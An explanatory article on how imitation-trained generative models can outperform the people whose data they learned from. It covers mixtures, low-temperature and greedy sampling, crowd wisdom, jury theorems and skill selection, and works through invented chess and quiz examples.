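# Generative models that outperform the people whose output they were trained on

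## What it means for a model to beat the people it learned from

A generative model is a computer program that produces new examples of the kind of data it was trained on, such as sentences, pictures or moves in a board game. The best-known are the language models behind chatbots. Most of these start out imitating people, because they are first trained to predict what a person wrote next, whether or not that person was right.

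A model trained to imitate people can outperform every one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on chess games played by weak amateurs, and it played better than all of them. A perfect copy of a mediocre player would play at that player's level, blunders included. The model had no stronger games to learn from, so its extra strength must have come from the weak games themselves.

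A demonstrator is anyone whose output is in the training data. Research papers usually use the word "expert" instead, even when the demonstrator is close to a beginner.

### Training, probabilities and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A chess model can work in the same way on the written record of a game.

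Training compares the model's probabilities with what people wrote. At each step, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the real next token. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

Suppose that in some chess position 60 per cent of players move a knight and 40 per cent push a pawn. A model that gives the knight move a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, because its loss is large whenever a player pushes the pawn. The model that matches the players' proportions has the lowest average loss, even if pushing the pawn loses the game.

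With many demonstrators, then, a perfectly trained imitator reproduces their mixture: the average of their output probabilities for each input. For k demonstrators, Zhang and colleagues write this as

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)],

where x is the input (a position, a question), y is an output, and each f is one demonstrator's habits written as probabilities. "Perfectly trained" is an idealisation, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. The equal weights are an idealisation too, since people choose what they write about. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, weight each demonstrator by how likely the input is to have come from that person, so that lawyers count for more on questions of law.

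The mixture may not resemble any individual player. If half the players always move the knight and the other half always push the pawn, the mixture gives each move a probability of one half, even though no player does.

Temperature is a setting applied after training that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. The formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T, then turns the scores into probabilities. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. At T = 0.5, "all" in the textbook example rises from 44 to 58 per cent, and at T = 0.1 it reaches about 95. As T approaches 0, the method becomes greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely token. Lowering the temperature only shifts weight towards whatever the mixture already favoured, without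 adding information about which outputs are good.

Researchers compare players and models by scoring their outputs, and they call this score the reward. In chess it can be the chance of winning after a move, and in a quiz it can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers use the reward only after training the imitating model, when they average it over a set of test inputs. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a model achieving a higher average reward than its best demonstrator.

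### Four standards for "better than humans"

The best demonstrator is only one possible yardstick. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four, and claims about superhuman AI often slide from one to another. Each compares the model's average squared error with a human figure:

- the average person's error (his "weak" standard);
- the error of people's average answer ("medium");
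- the error of the best person overall ("strong");
- the error of whoever did best on each question, chosen afresh every time ("super-strong").

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three people and two models each estimate four weights. The table gives their errors in pounds, with a plus sign for too high and a minus sign for too low.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average of the three answers | Model X | Model Y |
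|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | +6 | +6 | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| Question 2 | +2 | +4 | 0 | +2 | +3 | +2 |
| Question 3 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Question 4 | +4 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +3 | +2 |
| Average squared miss | 6 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The average person scores 14, where lower is better, the average answer scores 10, and Ada, the best person overall, scores 6. Picking the closest person on each question gives a score of 1. Model X, at 9, beats the average person and the average answer but loses to Ada. Model Y, at 4, also beats Ada, but on three of the four questions at least one person did better than it.

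The average answer can never do worse than the average person on this measure. The gap between them, 4 in the table, equals the spread of the three answers around their own average, so disagreement helps. Suppose the sign of each of Cleo's misses were reversed, so that she guessed low where she used to guess high. Her own score would stay at 19, but her errors would now offset Ben's, and the average answer would improve from 10 to about 1.1. Model Y would still beat Ada but would now lose to the average answer. Cunningham does not rank his medium and strong standards against each other because either can be harder to pass, depending on how much people's errors offset each other.

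He thinks imitation can easily meet every standard except the super-strong one, and that meeting that one takes more than cancelling noise or pooling specialists, two of the five mechanisms he describes. This requirement is a little too strict for numerical answers. If one person guesses five pounds too high and another guesses five pounds too low, their average is exactly right and beats them both. But a vote among fixed options can only return an option that somebody chose, so the crowd can at best tie with its best member on that question.

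From here on, "better" means better than the best demonstrator on average, Cunningham's strong standard, unless another one is named.

### The ox and the jury

The idea that a crowd can judge better than its members is much older than machine learning. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth competed to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Some were butchers and farmers, while others had little relevant knowledge. Galton borrowed the entry cards and analysed 787 of the guesses in *Vox Populi* (1907). The median, or middle guess when ranked, was 1207 lb, and he gave the true weight as 1198 lb.

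Galton's published figures for the ox's weight and the median guess were both slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the ox weighed 1197 lb and the median guess was 1208 lb. The mean guess equalled the true weight.

How impressive this is depends on the comparison. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so a median only 11 lb out easily beats the average competitor. Some of that success is automatic, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out, because if the truth lies above the median, the half of the crowd that guessed below the median is further off. Galton's table of percentiles implies that roughly one competitor in nine came closer than the median did. One of them guessed 1197 lb, so compared with the best competitor, the median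 lost and the mean tied.

The winner among 787 people guessing the weight of a single ox may have been lucky. Finding the best judge of cattle would require guesses about many oxen. For the same reason, the definition of transcendence compares average rewards over many inputs.

Chess moves and words cannot be averaged the way weights in pounds can. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that a mean needs a numerical scale and a median needs at least an ordering, while plurality rule, which picks the most common answer, works for any set of options. The closer precedent for generative models is therefore a theorem about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

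Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters, 75 per cent with eleven and 98 per cent with 101.

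Adding two voters to an existing jury shows why. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by a single vote. They correct a wrong verdict when the deciding voter was wrong and both newcomers are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The correction is more likely exactly when p is above one half. When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and with p = 0.4 the 101 voters are right about 2 per cent of the time.

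The requirement that p exceed one half relaxes when there are more than two options, as in chess, where a position may offer thirty legal moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry describes a result by Christian List and Robert Goodin for plurality voting, in which voters need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one. If a fifth of players find the best move and no other move attracts more than a seventh, a large enough group will almost certainly choose the best move.

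Independence is the assumption that fails most often in practice. Even if voters cast secret ballots and never speak to each other, they may make the same mistakes because they have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method.

The assumption of equal skill matters just as much for the strong standard. When every voter has the same p, beating the average voter is the same as beating the best one. But if one voter is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best voter alone. The classical theorem therefore shows that a crowd can beat its best member when the members are about equally good, but not whether it can when one member is much better than the rest.

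### Imitation and reward

Many AI systems exceed human level by methods that have little to do with crowds. In self-play, a program plays games against itself and learns which moves to repeat from whether it wins or loses. Cunningham notes that this is not imitation, because the result of a game does not depend on any human's judgement. Training on checkable rewards works similarly in mathematics and programming, where software can test whether an answer is correct. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds that attempts tasks, has a second model score its attempts, and then trains on the scored attempts.

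Training on human ratings is a less obvious case. People judge the model's outputs, and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Their ratings reflect what they can recognise, and people can often recognise a good summary or picture that they could not have produced. Cunningham cites a system trained this way, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been aiming at the qualities the raters looked for. He still counts fine-tuning on paid writers' answers as imitation, since the model then copies those writers instead.

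A model trained on a fixed set of human games or texts was not necessarily trained only to imitate them. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed dataset, but Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from their own work because it assumes reward labels and is explicitly designed to improve on the recorded behaviour.

What a model's success can prove depends on whether it learned by self-play or by imitation. A chess program trained by self-play that beats every grandmaster learned from the rules and millions of trial games, so human skill never limited it. A pure imitator is never told which outputs are good, so if it beats its demonstrators, the advantage must come from how it combines and extends what they did. Only this second kind of result bears on whether human skill limits what imitation can achieve. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of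 the field, practical work usually doesn't aim to surpass the demonstrator, and engineers value imitation for other things, such as replacing a slow algorithm with a fast network.

Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages in building a chatbot: pretraining on a huge body of text, instruction tuning on example responses, and finally alignment, which commonly uses human preferences. When a chatbot outscores doctors or lawyers on a test, we cannot tell from the score alone which stage gave it the advantage.

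## Proofs about averaging: when low-temperature sampling beats the best demonstrator

A proof can separate imitation from every later stage of training because its assumptions fix exactly what the model learns from. Zhang and colleagues imagine k demonstrators who can each answer every possible input. Inputs arrive at random, and a demonstrator picked uniformly at random answers each one from a finite list of possible outputs. The model that learns from these answers is the perfectly trained imitator described earlier.

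On every input, some outputs earn a higher reward than others. A demonstrator's score on an input is the sum of the rewards for each output, weighted by how often the demonstrator gives that output. The demonstrator's average reward, R(f), is the average of these scores over the test inputs.

### A perfect copy earns only the average

Such a model reproduces the mixture because the cross-entropy loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the mixture f̄, which the model cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the model, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The model's average reward then follows in one line:

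R(f̄) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ the largest R(f_i).

At temperature 1, the model averages the demonstrators' probabilities. This also averages their rewards, because R is the sum of each probability times a fixed reward. If three players find the best move 70, 50 and 30 per cent of the time, the model finds it 50 per cent of the time. An average can't be higher than its largest term, so the model cannot beat its best demonstrator, and it ties only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

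In a blog post about the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a complete beginner playing chess in front of an auditorium of players rated 1000, who call out moves. Sampling at temperature 1 is like picking a random spectator and playing the move that person called. Over many games, the beginner would play exactly as well as the average spectator. If he plays the loudest call instead, he avoids the blunders that only a few spectators would make.

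### Lowering the temperature

Greedy sampling always picks the plurality answer, the one with the most probability in the mixture, even if that is less than half. Zhang and colleagues prove that greedy sampling beats the best demonstrator if and only if there is some temperature T such that sampling at every temperature from T down to zero does too.

The proof rests on continuity. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the plurality answer approaches 1, split equally among any answers tied for first place. The average reward varies continuously with these probabilities, so it approaches the greedy reward. If the greedy reward is even slightly higher than the best demonstrator's, the reward at all sufficiently low temperatures is higher too. The converse is immediate because the range of temperatures includes zero, which is greedy sampling.

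This theorem does not rule out a middling temperature that succeeds where greedy sampling fails.

These proofs also define temperature in an unusual way. The standard formula, given in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is equivalent to dividing the model's raw scores by T. Zhang and colleagues instead divide each probability by T, raise e to that power, and rescale, which changes the mixture even at T = 1. For example, if one move has a probability of 50 per cent and five others have 10 per cent each, the leading move drops to about 23 per cent at T = 1. Their formula also gives some probability to moves that nobody ever plays.

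Both formulas keep the answers in the same order and approach greedy sampling as T approaches zero, so the theorem holds with either. Only the numerical values of T differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a temperature of 1 in their chess experiments as the original distribution, which fits the standard formula. All temperatures from here on use the standard formula.

### Demonstrators whom greedy sampling always beats

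Zhang and colleagues next look for demonstrators whom greedy sampling is certain to beat. The simplest case is a single player who knows the best move but, with probability ρ, picks a move uniformly at random instead. If there are thirty legal moves and ρ is 0.9, she plays the best move 13 per cent of the time and each of the other 29 moves 3 per cent of the time. The best move is still the most likely, so greedy sampling plays it every time. The same is true for any ρ below 1, because the random choice adds the same probability to every move and leaves the best one ahead by 1 − ρ.

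A model trained on only one player can outperform her by always doing what she does most often. Its results are compared with her actual play, including her mistakes, so outperforming her does not mean that the model has any knowledge she lacks.

Research on mislabelled training data uses a closely related condition. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call label errors "class-preserving" when each item's most likely recorded label is also its most likely true label. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, this holds in a ten-class problem as long as fewer than 90 per cent of labels are wrong. This corresponds to ρ below 1, because a random pick among ten labels is right 10 per cent of the time. But if people label wolves as dogs more often than as wolves, the condition fails for wolves, however accurate the labels are for other animals.

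With two demonstrators, greedy sampling can choose the right move even if both of them usually blunder. Suppose that in some position each player finds the right move 40 per cent of the time. The other 60 per cent of the time, one plays blunder A and the other plays blunder B. In an equal mixture of the two players, the right move has 40 per cent and each blunder has 30, so greedy sampling plays the right move. If each player instead voted for their most frequent move, the two blunders would tie.

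Zhang and colleagues also consider k specialists, each of whom always answers correctly in their own field and picks an answer uniformly at random outside it. With ten specialists and four options per question, the lawyer gets a legal question right and the other nine spread their guesses evenly, so the right answer gets 32.5 per cent of the probability and each wrong answer gets 22.5. Greedy sampling therefore gives the lawyer's answer on law and the doctor's on medicine, even though nobody has told the model who knows what. It answers everything correctly, which no specialist does if the test covers at least two fields.

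This proof depends heavily on the assumption that specialists guess randomly outside their own fields. If they instead favour one particular wrong answer over the right one, the right answer keeps the larger share of the mixture only while that preference is smaller than 1/(k − 1). The limit is about 11 percentage points with ten specialists and 1 point with a hundred, so a mild misconception is enough for the others to outvote the one person who knows the answer.

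### The plurality ceiling

Greedy sampling gets a perfect score in these idealised cases because the errors never gather on one wrong answer. A more general result covers any test on which each question has exactly one right answer, worth 1, and every other answer is worth 0. Greedy sampling gives the plurality answer to each question, so it scores 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over the test gives

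greedy accuracy = the share of questions on which the right answer is the plurality answer.

With greedy sampling, the model beats its best demonstrator exactly when the share of questions on which the right answer ranks first exceeds that demonstrator's accuracy. A question on which the right answer ties for first counts fractionally.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove a similar result for language models that answer a question many times and keep the most common answer. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a single correct attempt would be enough if there were a way to check answers, but a pure imitator has no way to do so.

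An invented example shows how the ceiling works. A hundred equally skilled players face a large set of chess positions, each with one right move. In the 80 per cent of positions that are ordinary, each player finds the right move half the time and plays each of five wrong moves 10 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are traps, where each player finds the right move 30 per cent of the time, makes one tempting mistake 60 per cent of the time and plays another wrong move 10 per cent of the time. Overall, every player is right 46 per cent of the time.

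| Temperature | Accuracy in ordinary positions | Accuracy in traps | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 20% | 71% |
| 0.23 | 99.5% | 5% | 80.6% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability. In an ordinary position, the right move then has a weight of 0.25 and the five wrong moves have 0.01 each, so the right move's share is 0.25/0.30, or 83 per cent.

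Lowering the temperature helps in ordinary positions but hurts in traps, where the greedy model never plays the correct move, even though every player plays it 30 per cent of the time. The model still beats all hundred players overall by a wide margin. Adding more players with the same habits would not raise its score, because the mixture would stay the same.

The best temperature in this example is slightly above zero. At 0.23, lowering the temperature further would barely improve the model's play in ordinary positions, and the model still finds a few right moves in the traps. Majority voting can show a similar reversal. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) reports that earlier work by Chen and colleagues found that adding votes does not always keep raising accuracy when a test mixes questions of different difficulty.

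If one of the hundred players instead found the right move 85 per cent of the time in every position, the plurality moves would stay the same, because she is only one player in a hundred. Greedy sampling would still score 80 per cent. The model would beat the other 99 players but lose to her, so this would no longer be transcendence. If she were right 80.3 per cent of the time, she would beat greedy sampling but lose to the same model at a temperature of 0.23.

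Although a single strong player makes the model's task harder, a sizeable minority of them can make it easier by changing the result of the vote. Suppose that the strong players choose the tempting mistake in the traps whenever they miss the right move. Once they make up more than 30 per cent of the crowd, the right move becomes more common than the mistake, so greedy accuracy rises from 80 to 100 per cent and the model beats even the strong players.

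Greedy sampling can also do worse than sampling at temperature 1. If 49 per cent of players choose the right answer to every question and 51 per cent all choose the same wrong one, greedy sampling is always wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 49 per cent of the time. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each question has one right answer, greedy sampling makes at most twice as many errors as sampling at temperature 1. Greedy sampling errs only where some wrong answer is at least as likely as the right one. On those questions the wrong answers together have at least half the probability, so sampling at temperature 1 errs at least half the time.

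That bound cannot guarantee a win, since it allows greedy sampling to do worse than the average demonstrator. Researchers who study combining classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, have looked for stronger guarantees. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) reports that pathological examples reach the bound's full factor of two. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) gives a condition called competence, which excludes such cases and ensures that a majority vote does at least as well as the average voter. Competence does not ensure that the vote does as well as the best voter, which is a much harder standard.

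Many tasks have several right answers, and these can split the vote. Suppose 24 per cent of players choose each of three winning moves, while 28 per cent choose the same blunder. Then 72 per cent of players choose a winning move, but greedy sampling always picks the blunder. Hanneke and colleagues' bound is therefore weaker for questions with up to ℓ right answers, rising from twice as many errors to ℓ + 1 times as many.

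In chess, some moves are also better than others without being simply right or wrong. The greedy model plays the most common move in each position, which may not be the best, and earns the average reward of those moves. Suppose 60 per cent of players choose a safe move with a 55 per cent chance of winning, 10 per cent find a brilliant move with a 90 per cent chance, and the rest make various blunders with a 10 per cent chance. Copying this mixture gives a 45 per cent chance of winning. Greedy sampling gives 55 per cent because it drops the blunders, although it also drops the brilliant move.

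A vote can only return an answer that somebody gave, so Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model could find solutions human experts could not.

### Limited data, unequal weights and long games

Real data is limited. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that after about move 15 the demonstrators can no longer cover every chess position, because there are too many possible games. If a position occurs only once in the records, there is only one recorded move, so no majority vote is possible. A model that matched those records exactly would give that move a probability of 1, even if it was a blunder.

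How many records a vote needs depends on how far the plurality answer is ahead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a bound for K independent answers. If the plurality answer leads its nearest rival by a margin γ, the vote misses it with a probability of at most

(number of rival answers) · e^(−Kγ²/2).

In the example's ordinary chess positions, the right move leads by 40 percentage points and has five rivals, so 78 recorded moves bring the chance of a miss below 1 per cent. If the lead were only 4 points, the bound would require about 7,800 moves.

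A chess model can therefore take a useful vote in rare positions only by pooling moves from similar ones, so it must learn which positions are alike. Zhang and colleagues mapped their model's internal representations of positions and found that the map reflected which side was winning, which is some evidence that the model learns this. Their finding makes pooling plausible, but the proofs do not cover it.

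Training for too long on limited data can also undo the benefit of averaging, because a flexible network starts to memorise individual mistakes. Toner and Storkey propose stopping when accuracy falls on held-out data that contains the same kind of mistakes. They prove that if errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, a model's error rate against the flawed labels rises linearly with its true error rate. With enough held-out data, the version of the model that agrees best with the flawed labels is therefore also the most accurate, and choosing it doesn't require correct labels.

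The conclusion also holds when demonstrators carry unequal weights, as long as each demonstrator's weight is the same for every input. If one player contributes half of the games, his habits make up half of the mixture, but a weighted average still cannot exceed its largest term. The conclusion changes when the weights vary with the input. If lawyers answer all the legal questions in the data and doctors answer all the medical ones, the model matches the lawyers on law and the doctors on medicine, even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues left this case to future work, and Abreu and colleagues later proved a theorem about it.

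The demonstrators' weights vary in a different way in chess, because each move affects which positions come next. Stronger players reach winning endgames more often, so they supply more of the moves recorded there. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the formula for a mixture in which each demonstrator's weight depends on the current state. This weighting doesn't let a temperature-1 imitator beat the best demonstrator, and a small example shows why.

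Suppose a player must get two moves right to win a game. Dora always gets the first move right and gets the second right half the time. Emil gets the first right half the time and always gets the second right. Each of them wins half their games. A model trained on equal numbers of their games gets the first move right 75 per cent of the time. Dora gets the first move right twice as often as Emil, so after a right first move the model gets the second right with a probability of two-thirds. It therefore wins 0.75 × 2/3, or 50 per cent, of its games, the same as the demonstrators' average. Greedy sampling picks the more likely move both times, so it wins every game.

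The greedy model combines Dora's opening with Emil's finish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this trajectory stitching and describes the Decision Transformer, a model trained to imitate recorded sequences given the result they achieved, as weak at it. Such a model may not reliably produce a combination that no single recorded sequence contains.

The proofs also assume that the temperature applies to whole outputs, but a language model applies it to one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues' chess model, for example, writes its moves character by character. Suppose that in some position 45 per cent of players choose the pawn move e4, 30 per cent the knight move Nf3 and 25 per cent the knight move Nc3. The most popular move is e4, but 55 per cent of the moves begin with N. Greedy sampling therefore writes N, then f and 3, and so plays the second most popular move.

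Karan and Du prove that lowering the temperature token by token is, in general, different from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, constructs a case in which the two methods favour almost entirely different strings, even though the strings are only two tokens long.

Small copying errors also matter more in long games, because one bad move can take the model into a position that no demonstrator ever reached, where it has little to imitate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the lost reward grows with the square of the number of steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more encouraging result for models trained with the logarithmic loss that language models use. For a fixed set of candidate strategies, its bound on how much the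 imitator's complete games differ from the demonstrator's does not include the number of steps.

Both results concern how closely an imitator copies its demonstrators, but a greedy model departs from them at every move where they disagree with one another. If it plays better than they do, it will reach positions that weak players rarely see, where the majority vote is based on fewer recorded moves. Only experiments can show whether its advantage lasts a whole game.

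## Proofs about specialists, combined knowledge and ranked demonstrations

Cancelling errors is only one of five ways in which Cunningham thinks an imitating model can beat the people it copies:

- Noise: people's errors can cancel out, as in the proofs about averaging.
- Specialization: people mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a medical question tends to answer as a doctor would.
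- Interpolation: a model can combine what different people recorded and answer a question that none of them could.
- Priors: a model may start with different assumptions about which patterns are likely, and so find one that people missed in their own records.
- Tacit knowledge: a model that has learned people's judgements can help to find things that people recognise as good but can't make themselves.

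Cunningham's example of better priors is hypothetical. A model trained on old astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, but whether the cycle improved its answer would depend on the prompt. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as the astronomers would, mistakes included. If the user instead gives it the start of a log entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model has to predict the observation itself, and the cycle helps. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people in this way.

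Tacit knowledge needs an extra search step. Suppose people judge advertisements accurately but can't explain their judgements well enough to write the best one. A model that predicts those judgements can score many candidate advertisements, and a search program can keep the highest-scoring one. This is closer to training on human ratings than to copying what people write, because the model imitates only the judging.

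### A question that neither person can answer

Cunningham works out interpolation in a small linear model. A question is a list of attributes, each set to +1 or −1. The answer is the sum of the attributes, each multiplied by a fixed weight that nobody knows at the start.

A hypothetical box has three switches and a display. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reading when it is up and subtracts the same amount when it is down. The amounts are 10, 3 and 2. Fay has seen readings of 15 with all the switches up and 9 with only the second one down. The difference between the readings is twice the second amount, so she knows that the second amount is 3. She knows only the sum of the other two, which is 12. Gus has seen readings of 15 with all the switches up and 11 with only the third one down, so he knows that the third amount is 2 and that the other two add up to 13.

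Cunningham's assumptions about prior beliefs imply that each person splits the unknown total evenly, so Fay guesses 6 and 6, and Gus guesses 6.5 and 6.5. A model trained on both people's readings can work out all three amounts.

| Switches that are down | True reading | Fay's answer | Gus's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Third | 11 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
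| Second and third | 5 | −3 | −2 | 5 |

The model answers 5 because the three recorded readings determine that answer: 9 + 11 − 15 = 5. No average of −3 and −2 equals 5. On this question the model does better than everybody, as the super-strong standard requires.

The result depends on Fay and Gus recording only what they saw. Cunningham conjectures that if they also wrote down their guesses for every other setting, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then answer −2.5 to the last question and 5.5 to the question in the second row, where Fay knew the reading was 9.

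The model must also assume the right kind of rule. Suppose the reading also rises by c when the second and third switches are in the same position, and falls by c when they differ. The three recorded readings become 15 + c, 9 − c and 11 − c. Simple addition still fits them perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the records, but it predicts 5 − 3c for the last setting, where the true reading is 5 + c.

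### Copying whoever writes about the subject

Abreu and colleagues sort the gains from imitation into three kinds, which roughly match the first three on Cunningham's list. In skill denoising, the model cancels out errors that differ from one demonstrator to another. In skill selection, it answers each question as people who know the subject do. In skill generalization, it combines what several demonstrators knew to answer questions that none of them could.

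Their theorem about skill selection concerns two demonstrators, a and b. Let g(a|x) be the share of the training text on input x that a wrote, and let r_a(x) be a's average reward on that input. If a model that reproduces the mixture beats both demonstrators, then the average over the test inputs of

[r_a(x) − r_b(x)] · [g(a|x) − g(b|x)]

must be positive. Roughly speaking, each demonstrator has to write more than the other where he or she is better.

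The proof starts from the model's expected reward on each input, which is the average of the two demonstrators' rewards, weighted by their shares of the text. The model's lead over a on that input is therefore g(b|x) · [r_b(x) − r_a(x)], since it differs from a only when it writes as b would. The model beats a only if the average of this quantity is positive, and beats b only if the average of g(a|x) · [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] is positive. Adding the two averages gives the expression in the theorem.

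This makes the condition necessary but not sufficient, because the sum can be positive even when one part is negative. Suppose a is right on 90 per cent of legal questions and 60 per cent of medical ones, while b is right on half of each. Suppose also that a writes 80 per cent of the legal text and half of the medical text. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, the theorem's expression averages +0.12, yet the model scores 68.5 per cent and a scores 75. The model does worse than a because b is worse than a at both subjects, so copying b never helps. For two demonstrators, the exact condition is that each of the two averages added in the proof is positive.

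In a more favourable case, a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's. Each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field. The model answers a legal question correctly with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent, and the probability is the same for a medical question.

| | Legal questions | Medical questions | Test with equal numbers of both |
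|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Doctor | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The model beats both authors by 18 points at temperature 1. The proof that an imitator at temperature 1 can't beat its best demonstrator doesn't apply here, because it holds only when each demonstrator's weight is the same on every input, and the lawyer's weight is 80 per cent on law and 20 per cent on medicine. On any single question the model still scores no higher than the better author, and it is worse at law than the lawyer. It wins overall because the test also scores the lawyer on medical questions, which she rarely writes about.

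The margin depends on the mix of questions in the test as well as on the training text. If 90 per cent of the questions were legal, the lawyer would score 84 per cent and beat the model. With these accuracies, the model beats her only when legal questions make up less than 80 per cent of the test, which is also her share of the legal text.

If the authors wrote equally about both fields, the model's score would fall to 60 per cent, the same as theirs. If each wrote only 20 per cent of the text in their own field, it would fall to 42 per cent. Cunningham expects something like this on subjects where the people who write most know least, such as conspiracy theories. He notes that when somebody asked GPT-4 in 2023 what Virgos are like, it listed their traits as an astrologer would.

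Lowering the temperature helps here too, but how much depends on the kind of mistakes the authors make. If their mistakes are random slips, the right answer has 78 per cent of the probability on every question, so greedy sampling is always right. If each author holds fixed beliefs, greedy sampling gives the lawyer's answer to every legal question and the doctor's to every medical one, and scores 90 per cent.

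Selection also offers some protection against the mild misconceptions that can outvote a lone specialist. If the people who hold misconceptions about law seldom write about it, those misconceptions get few votes. A lawyer who supplies more than half of the text on a legal question outvotes everybody else, even if they all agree on the same wrong answer.

This also applies beyond text. Cunningham gives the example of a program that learns to find tumours from scans, where a children's radiologist labelled the scans of children and a veterinary radiologist labelled those of animals. The program could outperform either radiologist on a mixed set, provided it can tell from each scan whether the patient is a child or an animal.

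### Simple rules and memorized facts

Skill selection requires a demonstrator who knows the answer. Abreu and colleagues study skill generalization with two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a particular film received. One demonstrator knows who wrote the film, another knows what awards the writer received, and nobody knows both. The mixture is undefined for such a question because nobody in the data answered it, so the model's answer depends on the rule it learned from other questions.

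Abreu and colleagues compare two rules that fit the training data equally well. One is a long list with an entry for every two-step question in the data. The other is a list of single facts, together with the instruction to look up one fact and then use the result to look up another. They measure complexity by the number of entries in the list, and add a fixed cost κ for the double lookup. If the data contain D different two-step questions and F single facts, the double lookup is the simpler rule when

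D > F + κ.

With 1,000 single facts and a cost of 100, memorizing is simpler if the data contain 500 two-step questions, and the double lookup is simpler if they contain 5,000. Only the double lookup applies to questions that join two people's facts, so in the second case a training method that favours the simplest fitting rule would produce a model that can attempt them.

How knowledge is divided among people affects how many examples of two-step answers there are. A demonstrator who knows three films by a writer and four other facts about her can answer twelve two-step questions, because each film leads to each of the four facts. If one person knows only the films and another knows only the facts, neither can answer any of the twelve. The model therefore has to learn the two-step lookup from people who know both halves of some questions before it can apply it to questions where nobody knows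 both.

The argument assumes that training picks the simplest rule, and that demonstrators make no mistakes within their own knowledge. It also leaves a gap, because a model that sees only two-step answers could use one internal label for the screenwriter in the film expert's facts and another in the award expert's facts. The double lookup would then work within each expert's knowledge but fail when it needs facts from both. Training on the single facts as well, as Abreu and colleagues did in their experiments, ties the screenwriter in both sets of facts to the same name.

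A model can also write out the intermediate step, first naming the screenwriter, as a film expert would, and then her award, as an awards expert would. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, because the data includes an expert on each step.

### Telling the learner what counts as good

In all of these cases, the model gets no information about which outputs are good. Researchers in robotics and control often supply some, partly because a robot may have only one teacher, so errors cannot cancel out across several teachers. They call plain copying "behavioural cloning", and several of their methods outperform the teacher by adding a modest amount of information to behavioural cloning.

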